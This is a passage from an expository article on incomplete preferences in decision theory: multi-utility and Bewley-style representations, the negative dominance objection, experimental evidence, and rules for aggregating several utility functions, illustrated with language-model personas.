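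The preferences do not show how much weight each persona has, either. The Trader's dissent leaves a pair unranked whether the model plays the Trader in 98 percent of its runs or in 1 percent. The weights could show up in how often the model chooses each option, but a preference relation does not record frequencies. The preferences also do not show the scale of the ratings. If the Trader multiplied every rating by 100, the unanimity relation would stay the same, although the average of the three personas' ratings would now rank options much as the Trader does.

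Adding a persona who cared only about A, with ratings of (1, 0, 0, 0), would make a difference. That persona would prefer the gamble on A to B at any positive *p*, so the limit would drop from 1/2 to 0. None of the original three utility functions is a combination of the other two and a constant, so by the uniqueness theorem, any finite set of functions that represents the personas' agreement about lotteries must include all three, up to the choice of zero and unit. Representing that agreement therefore takes at least three utility functions, although two rankings were enough for their agreement about options received for certain.

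Lotteries also distinguish the personas from the three devotees, with ratings such as (2, 1, 1, 0), who matched them on options that involved no chance. Like the personas, the devotees agree in rating B at least as high as the gamble on A exactly when *p* is at most 1/2. If the prize is C instead, the limit is still 1/2 for the devotees but 1/3 for the personas, because the Trader rates C three times as high as B. A researcher who had recorded the personas' utilities beforehand could therefore predict both the exact limits and which pairs the model should leave unranked.

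### Functions that respect every strict preference

At *p* = 1/2, the Carer and the Scholar prefer B to the gamble on A, and the Trader is indifferent. The unanimity relation therefore ranks B strictly above the gamble, but someone who maximized only the Trader's utility might choose the gamble. With the four certain options, each persona respected all the strict preferences, so this problem did not arise.

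*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) avoids the problem by changing the continuity axiom. The new axiom requires a strict preference between two lotteries to survive any sufficiently small change in either one. With independence and a further condition on indifference, this yields a compact set of continuous utility functions that all respect every strict preference. In the example, B would be strictly better than the gamble for every *p* below 1/2 and incomparable with it at exactly 1/2. This pattern violates the continuity axiom of Dubra and colleagues. Evren shows that the two approaches are compatible only when the agent has no strict preferences or no incomparable options.

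His version makes choices easier to analyze. If every mixture of the available lotteries is also available, a lottery is unbeaten exactly when it maximizes the expected value of some function in the set. Each function, or possible self, therefore corresponds to a way the agent might choose. Evren instead compares the agent of Dubra and colleagues to a coalition of distinct individuals who act on what they all accept.

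*A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno 2017) keeps the original continuity axiom and still obtains a set in which every function respects every strict preference. As with certain options, the method adds a small multiple of a one-way utility to each function. In the example, adding a tenth of the fourth persona's ratings to the Trader's gives (2.2, 1.2, 3.2, 0). This modified Trader strictly prefers B at *p* = 1/2 and becomes indifferent only at about 0.545. Adding a hundredth instead lowers that point to about 0.505. All such modified functions together reproduce the limit of 1/2, but the set must contain infinitely many of them and exclude the Trader's original ratings, which they approach.

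### Infinitely many prizes

Dubra and colleagues left open whether their result extends to lotteries over an arbitrary set of prizes when each lottery has only finitely many possible prizes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, shows that it does when the set of prizes is finite or countably infinite, given a suitable continuity axiom. For every uncountable set of prizes, some preferences satisfy the axioms but have no multi-utility representation.

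McCarthy and colleagues generalize the problem to mixture spaces, which are sets whose elements can be mixed in any proportion, such as lotteries or recipes for coffee with milk and sugar. They use a mild continuity axiom: if every mixture of *x* and *y* that contains some *x* is strictly preferred to *z*, then *y* ≽ *z*. Together with a two-way version of independence, which also allows common components to be cancelled, this axiom guarantees a representation whenever the space has countably many dimensions. In every space with uncountably many dimensions, some preferences satisfy both axioms but have no representation.

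Adding an axiom called countable domination closes this gap. It requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that, for any other ranked pair, the difference in value is at most a finite multiple of the difference for some pair on the list. The axiom is sufficient but not necessary. Lotteries over *n* prizes have only *n* − 1 dimensions, so these difficulties cannot arise in an experiment with a finite list of prizes.

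### The objection from negative dominance

Not everyone accepts independence for incomplete preferences. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who would be glad to gain an apple and an orange. She cannot say whether gaining four apples and losing two oranges would be better than keeping what she has, and the same is true of gaining four oranges and losing two apples. Someone offers to toss a coin to decide which of the two trades she makes. On average she would gain one apple and one orange, which suggests that she should accept. But whichever way the coin lands, she will get a trade that she does not prefer to keeping what she has.

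Lederman proposes negative dominance, a principle that rules out preferring the coin toss here. It requires that an agent strictly prefer one lottery to another only if she strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this principle.

Lederman derives the conflict with independence from one further assumption, which is that the consumer values a lottery over apples alone, or over oranges alone, at its average. The derivation runs as follows:

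1. A fair bet of four apples is as good as the status quo, and so is a fair bet of four oranges. By independence, a coin toss between the two bets is also as good as the status quo. It has four equally likely outcomes: gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges and losing four oranges.
2. Add four oranges to the outcome in which she loses four apples, and four apples to the outcome in which she loses four oranges. The lottery is now strictly better than the status quo.
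3. In two of the four outcomes she now gains four oranges, and she either keeps her apples or loses four. These average out to gaining four oranges and losing two apples. The other two average out to gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
4. By independence, a coin toss between these two trades is strictly better than the status quo, which negative dominance forbids.

Lederman shows that the conflict also arises if the consumer accepts sufficiently favorable exchanges of apples for oranges, and if she is averse to risk.

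It can also arise with the three personas. Suppose they each rate a fifth option, E, at 1.5. The Scholar prefers E to A, the Trader prefers E to B, and the Carer prefers E to C. Because the other two disagree each time, E is incomparable with all three options. But a lottery that gives A, B and C equal chances has an expected utility of 2 for every persona, so they all prefer it to E.

A stronger principle would be much less plausible. It says that two equally weighted lotteries are incomparable whenever their outcomes can be paired so that each pair is incomparable. Suppose A+, the improved version of A, is still incomparable with B, and a similarly improved B+ is incomparable with A. The principle then implies that a coin toss between A+ and B+ is incomparable with one between A and B, yet the first toss is obviously better. Negative dominance does not have this implication, because A+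 is strictly better than A.

Lederman himself gives up independence. He constructs a theory that satisfies both negative dominance and stochastic dominance, but he has not found a simple utility formula for it. The theory implies that a coin toss between two bets, each exactly as good as the status quo, need not be as good as the status quo. He acknowledges that the usual explanation for violations of independence, a concern for security, does not seem to apply here.

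*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) uses negative dominance to argue against incompleteness itself, as a claim about what is good for people or morally better. The paper combines negative dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Given modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out incompleteness.

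Defenders of independence can instead reject negative dominance. The Carer likes the lottery over A, B and C because of the chance of A, the Scholar because of the chance of B, and the Trader because of the chance of C. They can agree that the lottery is better than E without agreeing that any one of its outcomes is. An agent that did not prefer the lottery would be overriding a ranking common to all its utility functions.

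This reply is strongest if the utility functions belong to separate characters, as in Evren's coalition. It is weaker for a single person with unresolved values, who knows before the draw that she will not prefer the result to E. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) offers a separate argument, based on sequences of choices, for a variant of independence. However, it addresses the violations that Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg described, which are different in kind from Lederman's.

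Preferences represented by a set of utility functions need not violate negative dominance. Lederman proves that they satisfy both principles if the set contains every function that never rates more fruit lower than less. Such a set includes functions that assign only 0 or 1, which can prevent a preference for the troublesome lotteries. In the persona example, suppose a fourth character gave 1 to E and to anything the others all rate at least as high as E, and 0 to everything else. This character would rate the lottery over A, B and C at 0, making the lottery incomparable with E. Without such a character, a model whose preferences are exactly those shared by the Carer, the Scholar and the Trader must prefer the lottery to E, even though it has no preference between E and any of the lottery's outcomes.

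## Disagreement in beliefs as well as tastes: Bewley's theorem and its extensions

The Carer, the Scholar and the Trader disagree about how good the prizes are, but all accept the stated odds of each lottery. Most real choices come without stated odds. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory*, a 1986 paper published in a journal in 2002, turns this distinction into a theory of incomplete preferences. Bewley's agent knows what she wants but has no settled view of how likely events are. She prefers one option to another only if it is better on every view of the probabilities she considers possible.

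### One utility function, many probabilities

Suppose that the world can be in one of *n* states, such as rain or no rain, and that option *x* gives the prize *x*₁ in state 1, *x*₂ in state 2, and so on. Bewley's representation consists of one utility function *u* and a set *Π* of probability distributions over the states, such that

*x* ≽ *y* exactly when *π*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *πₙu*(*xₙ*) ≥ *π*₁*u*(*y*₁) + … + *πₙu*(*yₙ*) for every *π* in *Π*.

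Bewley started from strict preference. The version here uses weak preference, ≽, and follows Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon's *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018). By the theorem, preferences have such a representation if they satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, apart from completeness. If they are also complete, *Π* contains a single distribution.

For example, a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow. A bettor thinks the chance of rain is between 40 and 60 percent, and her utility is the number of dollars she has.

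| Price of the ticket | Expected gain if the chance is 40% | Expected gain if the chance is 60% | How she ranks buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1 | $3 | Better than not buying |
| $5 | −$1 | $1 | Unranked |
| $7 | −$3 | −$1 | Worse than not buying |

She accepts the ticket at $3, refuses it at $7, and cannot rank the two options at any price strictly between $4 and $6. If she thought the chance could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, she could not rank them at any price strictly between $2 and $8. In this model, the size of *Π* measures how incomplete the preferences are.

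The proof can use the same cone of improvements as the theorem about lotteries. Nau (2006) remarks in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that probabilities and utilities merely trade places. An exchange (*r*, *d*) now lists the change in utility in each state, *r* if it rains and *d* if it stays dry, so buying the ticket at $5 is the exchange (5, −5). The bettor accepts an exchange when 0.4*r* + 0.6*d* and 0.6*r* + 0.4*d* are both at least 0. For any exchange outside this cone, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a weight for each state. No weight is negative, because the agent welcomes a gain in any state, and dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities.

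Bewley's agent can rank any two lotteries with known odds, since she has only one utility function. An agent with one belief and several utility functions may not be able to. But the second agent can always rank a ticket that pays $10 if it rains against one that pays $10 if it snows, provided that all her utility functions favor having the $10. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the first agent indecisive in beliefs and the second indecisive in tastes. It shows that a preference satisfies independence, continuity and a partial form of completeness exactly when it fits one of these two models.

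### Inertia

At a price of $5, the bettor's preferences do not determine whether she buys. Lopomo and colleagues call an option maximal if she prefers no available alternative to it, and optimal if she ranks it at least as high as every alternative. At $5, buying and not buying are both maximal, but neither is optimal.

Bewley therefore adds the assumption of inertia, which says that the agent has a status quo and accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) suggests that inertia is a reasonable model of the choice between an established medical treatment and a new one. With inertia, the bettor does not buy the ticket at $5, and if she already owned it, she would not sell it for $5 either. She has the same options and preferences in both cases and only her starting point differs, so inertia cannot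 follow from her preferences alone. Someone with the same preferences could also toss a coin to choose between the ticket and $5 without acting against any of them.

According to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), the inertia assumption is meant to prevent a series of mutually inconsistent decisions. Without inertia, the bettor might buy the ticket for $5.50 and then sell it for $4.50. Her preferences allow both trades, but the two together leave her $1 poorer whatever the weather. With inertia, she would not have bought the ticket.

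Inertia cannot determine a choice when there is no status quo. A forced-choice question about which of two policies is better usually has none, so even a language model that fits Bewley's theory perfectly could give either answer.

### Personas who want the same things

A language model can imitate both a geologist and a flat-earther. Suppose both care only about money and value every dollar equally. Each can buy a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if a new survey finds that the Earth is round. The geologist thinks this is 99 percent likely and expects to gain $49. The flat-earther thinks it is 1 percent likely and expects to lose $49. Their unanimity relation leaves the ticket and the $50 unranked, even though they have the same tastes.

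A researcher who recorded only how the two characters rate guaranteed outcomes would find no difference between them, and might predict that they would agree about the ticket. To predict the gap, the researcher would also need to record their beliefs.

A researcher can't tell from the gap alone whether it comes from a difference in beliefs or in tastes. If the researcher treats the ticket as just another option, the geologist rates it at 99 and the flat-earther at 1, and both rate the $50 at 50. These ratings form an ordinary multi-utility representation and look exactly like a difference in taste. Many policy questions have the same ambiguity, because the answer depends both on what a policy would do and on whether that would be good.

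Supplying the missing facts can separate the two sources of disagreement. If both characters accept the result of the survey, they will agree about the ticket. The Carer and the Trader, however, may still disagree when they have no factual questions left. This method works only if the characters believe what they are told, and a convincing flat-earther persona might not.

### Beliefs and tastes in pairs

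Personas can differ in both beliefs and tastes. Suppose an Angler wants the water in a lake to rise and a Farmer wants it to fall. Each gives the desired change a utility of 1, the opposite change −1, and no change 0. An engineering project will either raise or lower the water level. The Angler is 90 percent sure that it will raise the level, and the Farmer is 90 percent sure that it will lower it. Each gives the project an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so they both prefer it to leaving the lake alone, for opposite reasons.

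Whether a model built from these two characters should prefer the project depends on how their beliefs and tastes combine, and Nau describes two possibilities. If the representation is a set of fixed pairs of one belief and one utility function, it includes only the Angler and the Farmer, and the project ranks higher. If it is a set of beliefs and a separate set of utility functions, with every combination allowed, it also includes someone with the Angler's tastes and the Farmer's beliefs. That person values the project at −0.8, which leaves it unranked.

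Fixed pairs of beliefs and values are the natural choice if a model always plays whole characters, while free combination would suit a model that takes its facts from one source and its values from another. Nau finds no compelling axioms for free combination, but notes that it arises naturally when analysts assess beliefs and values independently, as they often do.

A third possibility is to average the members' tastes and keep all their beliefs. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes principles from Danan and colleagues under which a group behaves like a single Bewley agent, whose utility function combines those of the members and whose set of probabilities includes all of theirs. With equal weights, the Angler's and the Farmer's utilities cancel out, so the group is indifferent to a project that both members favor.

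### Why fixed pairs are hard to axiomatize

When only tastes or only beliefs vary, averaging two members of the set gives another possible member. This is no longer true when each member is a fixed pair of a probability and a utility function. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who gave the first axioms for such preferences in 1995, illustrated the problem with an example that Nau retells. There are two states and three prizes. The worst prize has utility 0, the best has utility 1, and the third is in between. One character assigns probability 0.1 to state 1 and utility 0.1 to the middle prize. Another assigns them 0.3 and 0.4.

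Averaging the two characters' expected utilities ranks options in a way that agrees with both characters whenever they agree with each other. In state 1, the best prize contributes an average of (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 to expected utility, and the middle prize contributes (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4)/2 = 0.065, so the middle prize is worth 0.065/0.2 = 0.325 of the best prize. In state 2, the contributions are 0.8 and 0.185, so the middle prize is worth about 0.231 of the best prize. The average therefore represents someone whose tastes depend on the state, although neither character's tastes do.

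Seidenfeld and colleagues then require the middle prize to be strictly better than a 10 percent chance of the best prize and strictly worse than a 40 percent chance of it. Each character is indifferent in one of these comparisons, so neither satisfies both requirements. The resulting preferences still obey all the axioms, but only averages with state-dependent tastes agree with those preferences. Since the set of pairs may not be convex, separating hyperplanes are hard to apply, and the original proof used transfinite induction instead.

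Nau first lets utility depend on the state, which makes the set convex again, and then restricts it. The usual restriction is an axiom called state-independence, which says, for example, that if an agent prefers one lottery to another given that it rains, and rain has a probability above some positive minimum, she must have the same preference given that it stays dry. With complete preferences, this ensures a single belief and a single utility function. With incomplete preferences, there may be few rankings to carry over between states, and the axiom ensures only that at least one pair of a belief and a utility function agrees with the agent's preferences.

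In one of Nau's examples, every pair that agrees with the agent's stated preferences gives a particular lottery an expected utility of at least 0.564, but the usual axioms commit her only to 0.5. A stronger version of state-independence removes this discrepancy and yields a representation consisting only of pairs.

In *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) provide two more sets of axioms for agents whose beliefs and tastes are both incomplete. Rudloff and Ulus (2020) note in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* that Galaabaatar and Karni assume finitely many states and prizes. This assumption is not a problem for an experiment with a fixed list of questions.

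Even complete preferences do not fully separate belief from taste. A person who bets as though rain had a probability of 0.6 may believe exactly that, or she may think rain and dry weather equally likely but value each extra dollar 1.5 times as much when it rains. Her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, which is the same in both cases up to scale. Nau therefore calls the assumption of state-independent utility "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". An experimenter who attributes gaps to beliefs or to tastes has to rely on that assumption or on what people report about themselves.

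### An experiment on the source of the gaps

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. The second pays more on average if the chance of a verb is below about 36 percent. A participant who thought the chance was somewhere between 30 and 40 percent might therefore be unable to rank them. A participant who was sure the chance was one third might still hesitate, because the second gamble then pays only 33 cents more on average and is much riskier.

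Each participant compared 25 gambles with each of these two, then repeated all 50 comparisons in a second format. The order of the formats was randomized. In the unforced format, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they did not know how they ranked them. In the forced format, they had to pick one. The researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn from their unforced answers which gambles they liked, and might use this to choose a gamble for them. It would ignore any comparison where they said they did not know.

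In the unforced format, 39 percent of participants said at least once that they did not know. This answer made up about 3 percent of all responses, and about 7 percent of responses from those who used it. Participants seemed to distinguish it from indifference. When the researchers asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they did not know.

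Uncertain beliefs explained little of this. Among participants who said they were unsure of the chance of a verb, 43 percent reported at least one gap, against 36 percent of those who were sure. The difference was only marginally significant, and people with wider ranges of belief were no more likely to report gaps. The researchers then told about 300 new participants the exact chance, which was 1/3 for half of them and 1/2 for the rest. Of these participants, 37 percent reported a gap, almost the same share as before. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps come mainly from imprecise tastes, which here means uncertainty about how much risk to accept.

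They reach this conclusion largely by elimination, but some people in the main experiment may have had trouble working out what a gamble was worth, rather than deciding how much risk they wanted. In a further treatment, the researchers hid some of the payments and wrote others as awkward formulas, and 76 percent of participants reported at least one gap. The main experiment also doesn't show that beliefs rarely matter elsewhere. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl found that about half of their subjects behaved consistently with a generalization of Bewley's model.

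The forced format made choices less coherent. About 4.0 percent of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 percent of strict preferences in the unforced format, or 3.3 percent counting violations that involved indifference. In 14 percent of the comparisons where participants had stated a strict preference, they picked the other gamble when forced to choose. These reversals were most common in the comparisons that other participants said they could not make, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles.

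If every reversal counts as a hidden gap, 98 percent of participants had incomplete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that reversals could also come from random choice, which their data cannot distinguish from incompleteness. The correlation does not distinguish them either, since people may make more random errors in comparisons that are hard for everyone.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, work out which choices broad classes of complete preferences would allow, and treat any other choice as evidence that the person could not rank the options. More flexible models of complete preferences also could not explain many of the choices that conflicted with standard expected utility theory. The results suggest that people deliberately randomize because they are indifferent, because they want to hedge, or because their preferences are incomplete.

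## How an agent with several utility functions chooses

The Carer, the Scholar and the Trader all put D last, and their unanimity relation leaves A, B and C unranked. An agent with these three utility functions needs a further rule to choose among A, B and C. It could give every persona a veto, add up their ratings, hold a majority vote, or pick one persona at random and do what it would do. No agent that follows one of these rules would choose D over another option, but the rules lead to different choices among the other three.

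### A veto for every persona

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, compares an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee that trades only by unanimous consent. One member always wants pepperoni on a pizza, and the other always wants mushrooms. They will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and swap that for one with both. But they won't swap a pizza with only pepperoni for one with only mushrooms, or the reverse.

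Suppose each of the three personas vetoes any change that would lower its own utility. An agent that starts with D accepts whichever of A, B and C it is offered first, then refuses to swap it for either of the others. If it has A, the Carer and the Trader block a move to B, and the Carer blocks a move to C. It would still accept A+, the improved version of A that every persona rates half a point higher. The agent's final option depends on the order of the offers, even though its rule is not random. The agent also never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, because no persona consents to a loss.

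Wentworth treats this dependence on history as a sign of hidden state. A traveler might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. Her preferences look contradictory until one splits "New York" into two states, one for each route. No trade leads from one of these states to the other, so her choices can't reveal a preference between them. The distribution of wealth among traders is a similar hidden variable in financial markets. Two markets with the same prices can hold different portfolios because different traders have become rich.

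Like Bewley's inertia, the veto rule provides no answer to a forced choice between A and B when the agent has neither.

### Weighted sums and Harsanyi's theorem

An agent can always choose if it gives each persona a weight and adds up the weighted ratings. With weights of 0.5 for the Carer, 0.3 for the Scholar and 0.2 for the Trader, the totals are:

- A: 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2
- B: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.1
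- C: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7
- D: 0

This is a complete ranking, with A first. Other weights give other rankings. If the Carer has a weight of 0.2, the Scholar 0.5 and the Trader 0.3, B comes first with 2.2, followed by C with 2.1 and A with 1.7.

Under certain assumptions, the only way to combine the personas is to add up their ratings. Harsanyi showed this for a society and its members in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that the preferences of society and of each member over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. Suppose also that society ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does (the Pareto principle). Then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with nonnegative weights, plus a constant.

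The uniqueness theorem for lotteries leads to the same conclusion. If society's utility function were not such a weighted sum, it would lie outside the cone generated by the members' utility functions and the constant functions. There would then be two lotteries, p and q, such that every member ranks p at least as high as q but society strictly prefers q, which the Pareto principle forbids.

Harsanyi assumes that society's preferences are complete. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, build on a theorem by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon that drops this assumption. Society may then have several utility functions, and the Pareto principle requires only that each be a weighted sum of the members' functions. The single function with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 meets this requirement. So does the set of the three personas' own functions, because each is a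 weighted sum that gives one persona a weight of 1 and the others 0. The Pareto principle therefore doesn't settle whether an agent made up of personas should have complete preferences.

The principle even allows society to rank options that none of its members can compare. Suppose that all three personas had the same two utility functions and could not decide between them. Society could adopt just one of the functions and rank everything. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out with a second principle: if no member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, society must not do so either. So if some members prefer one policy to a second and the rest can't compare them, society can't rank the second at least as high as the first. If everyone agrees that some outcome is strictly better than some other outcome, the two principles imply that a society whose members all have the same set of utility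 functions must have that set too, apart from differences of zero and unit.

The weights are hard to interpret because the totals depend on the scale of each persona's ratings. If the Trader's ratings were 10 times as large, the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give 5.8 for A, 3.9 for B and 7.1 for C, so C, the Trader's favorite, would come first. All three personas' ratings run from 0 to 3, but this common scale is only a convention.

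*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) discusses a related criticism by the economist Amartya Sen. Harsanyi thought he had found a new foundation for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the sum of people's welfare. Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem only describe choices between lotteries and need not measure welfare. John Weymark added that even the sum is optional, because one could represent the same preferences with other functions, and society's function would then no longer be a linear sum of the members'.

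Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by also assuming an observer who already ranks guaranteed outcomes by adding up people's welfare, and who can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical conditions, the welfare functions must then also describe people's choices between lotteries. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must maximize a weighted sum of those same functions, possibly with unequal weights. A researcher describing a language model as a weighted sum of personas would similarly need some independent way to compare the personas' ratings before the weights meant anything.

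### Majority vote

A majority vote uses only the order of each persona's ratings, so it avoids the problem of scale. But with one vote per persona, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a dealer could take money from the agent just as he could from the stamp collector.

Unequal weights don't necessarily remove the cycle. Only the Scholar prefers B to A, so A's share against B is 1 minus the Scholar's weight. B's share against C is 1 minus the Trader's weight, and C's share against A is 1 minus the Carer's. All three shares exceed one half if every persona has less than half of the weight, so weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 still produce a cycle. A persona with more than half of the weight wins every vote. If the Carer has a weight of 0.5, the Scholar 0.3 and the Trader 0.2, A beats B by 0.7 to 0.3 and B beats C by 0.8 to 0.2, but A and C tie.

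When there is a cycle, the agent can still choose among all three options by holding two votes in a row, but the result depends on the order of the votes, because the option left out of the first vote always wins the second. If A first faces B, A wins and then loses to C, whereas if B first faces C, B wins and then loses to A.

### Drawing one persona at random

The agent can also draw a persona at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow that persona's ranking. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is then the total weight of the personas that rank *x* higher. With equal weights, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A each two thirds of the time. The table compares the rules for these three pairs.

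| Rule | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Keeps what it has | Keeps what it has | Keeps what it has |
| Weighted sum (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | A | B | A |
| Majority vote (equal weights) | A | B | C |
| Random persona (equal weights) | A in 2/3 of draws | B in 2/3 of draws | C in 2/3 of draws |

If the agent draws a persona at random and every persona rates *x* above *y*, it chooses *x* with probability 1. If even one persona with a positive weight rates *y* higher, the agent sometimes chooses *y*. It therefore never chooses D over A, B or C, but its choice between any two of those three varies.

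The unanimity relation ranks B strictly above a gamble with equal chances of A and D, although the Trader is indifferent between B and the gamble. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it draws the Trader, it will choose B only five sixths of the time. The agent is therefore certain to choose an option only if every persona strictly prefers it, or if the agent always breaks ties in its favor.

These frequencies depend on the weights, whereas the unanimity relation is the same for any positive weights. If the Carer has a weight of 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each, the agent chooses A over B 99 percent of the time. An observer could easily miss the Scholar's dissent, since the agent has about a 37 percent chance of choosing A in every one of 100 independent trials.

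The agent's choices also depend on how often it draws a new persona. If it keeps one persona for a whole conversation, its answers there are complete and transitive, and any conflict appears only between conversations. If it draws again for each question, its answers can conflict within a conversation. With equal weights, it will then give cyclic answers to the three questions in the table one third of the time. It can also end up, after a series of trades, with an option that every persona ranks below the one it started with. An agent with A+ might draw the Scholar and swap it for B, then draw the Carer or the Trader and swap B for plain A. The probability of this sequence is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. Under the veto rule, the agent would have kept A+.

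Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, doubt that such an agent is rational. They compare it to a politician who, each time he gives an opinion, acts as an unflinching republican or an astute socialist with equal probability. Most people would not call this politician consistent, even though each of the two characters is.

To judge such cases, they use a method from Peter Fishburn that turns choice frequencies into definite choices. An observer picks a threshold *λ* between 0 and 1 and counts an option as chosen if its probability is at least *λ* times that of the most likely option. The observer then checks whether some preference relation, possibly an incomplete one, explains all the choices. When the personas have equal weights, the less likely option in each pair among A, B and C is half as likely as the other. If *λ* is at most 1/2, both options count as chosen,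 which fits the unanimity relation. If *λ* is higher, only the majority's choice counts, and the choices form a cycle again. The same frequencies can therefore fit either incomplete or cyclic preferences, depending on the observer's threshold.

Some people's choices have this pattern too. Using data from two experiments on repeated choice, Ok and Tserenjigmid found that four of the 26 participants had cycles among their more frequent choices, even though drawing a complete ranking at random could explain all their choices.

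### Will the personas agree to complete their preferences?

Four years after proposing the committee model, Wentworth concluded that it was unstable. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that members with vetoes would do better by agreeing to give up some of those vetoes. In their example, two people who share a pizza both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But one blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and the other blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can miss a chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

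The three personas can run into the same problem. Suppose the agent has a 40 percent chance of starting with A and a 60 percent chance of starting with B. If it starts with A, someone will offer B in exchange. If it starts with B, someone will offer A+ in exchange. The Carer and the Trader veto the first swap, and the Scholar vetoes the second.

The personas could make a deal in advance. The Carer and the Trader give up their veto over the swap from A to B. In return, the Scholar gives up the veto over the swap from B to A+ with probability 2/3, using a random draw made before any offers arrive. The agent still ends up with B 60 percent of the time, but the other 40 percent of the time it gets A+ instead of A.

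| | Expected utility with vetoes | Expected utility with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Carer | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Scholar | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Trader | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The random draw makes the deal acceptable to everyone. If the Scholar gave up the veto for certain, the agent would have B only 40 percent of the time, and the Scholar's expected utility would fall to 2.1.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. They argue that such an agent can always make a deal that shifts some probability from the worse of the first two options to the better, while keeping the frequency of the third the same. The agent should therefore keep making deals until no strong incompleteness is left, and a single utility function then describes which trades it makes. If the agent's completed preferences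 also cover lotteries and satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, that function must be a weighted sum of its original utility functions, and a trade no longer has to be acceptable to every one of them.

The agent's preferences over the original four options are not strongly incomplete, because its only rankings are between D and each of the other three. On this account, the agent already maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to A, B and C and 0 to D. This description counts a refusal to swap A for B as indifference, and it fails once A+ becomes available.

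The argument also has several conditions:

- The personas must have similar beliefs about which offers will arrive. If the Scholar expected few chances to move from A to B, the deal would look like a loss.
- They must be able to bind themselves. Once the agent has B and someone offers A+, the Scholar would gain by going back on the deal.
- They must be free to make any agreement and must not fail to reach one. There are usually many ways to share the gains, and they could disagree about which to choose.
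- They must look ahead when they make the deal, even though they look only at the next trade when they use their vetoes.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the last combination is odd, but suggest that a designer, evolution or the training of an AI system could do the looking ahead. For a language model, it is easier to imagine training doing this than the personas negotiating with one another.

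If any of these conditions fails, the argument may fail too. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) offers a way to resist it even when they all hold. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, rules out any that is strictly worse than another available plan, and chooses freely among the rest. It also avoids later choices that would leave it with something strictly worse than another acceptable plan would have given it. If such an agent has A and knows about both offers, it can keep A, swap it for B, or go on from B to A+. It rejects the first plan because A+ is strictly better than A. It may follow either of the others, and its preferences still don't rank B against A+. The agent avoids the loss without any deal, and Petersen proves that the rule also works when the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

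Unexpected offers are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent gives up A for B and then discovers that it can swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. It should refuse, because otherwise it would end up with something worse than the A it started with. It then behaves as though it preferred B to A−, even though its preferences don't rank the two. Petersen shows that this can't happen if no new options appear. Even if they do, the agent can always choose freely among at least some of its options, given some assumptions about which options are comparable.

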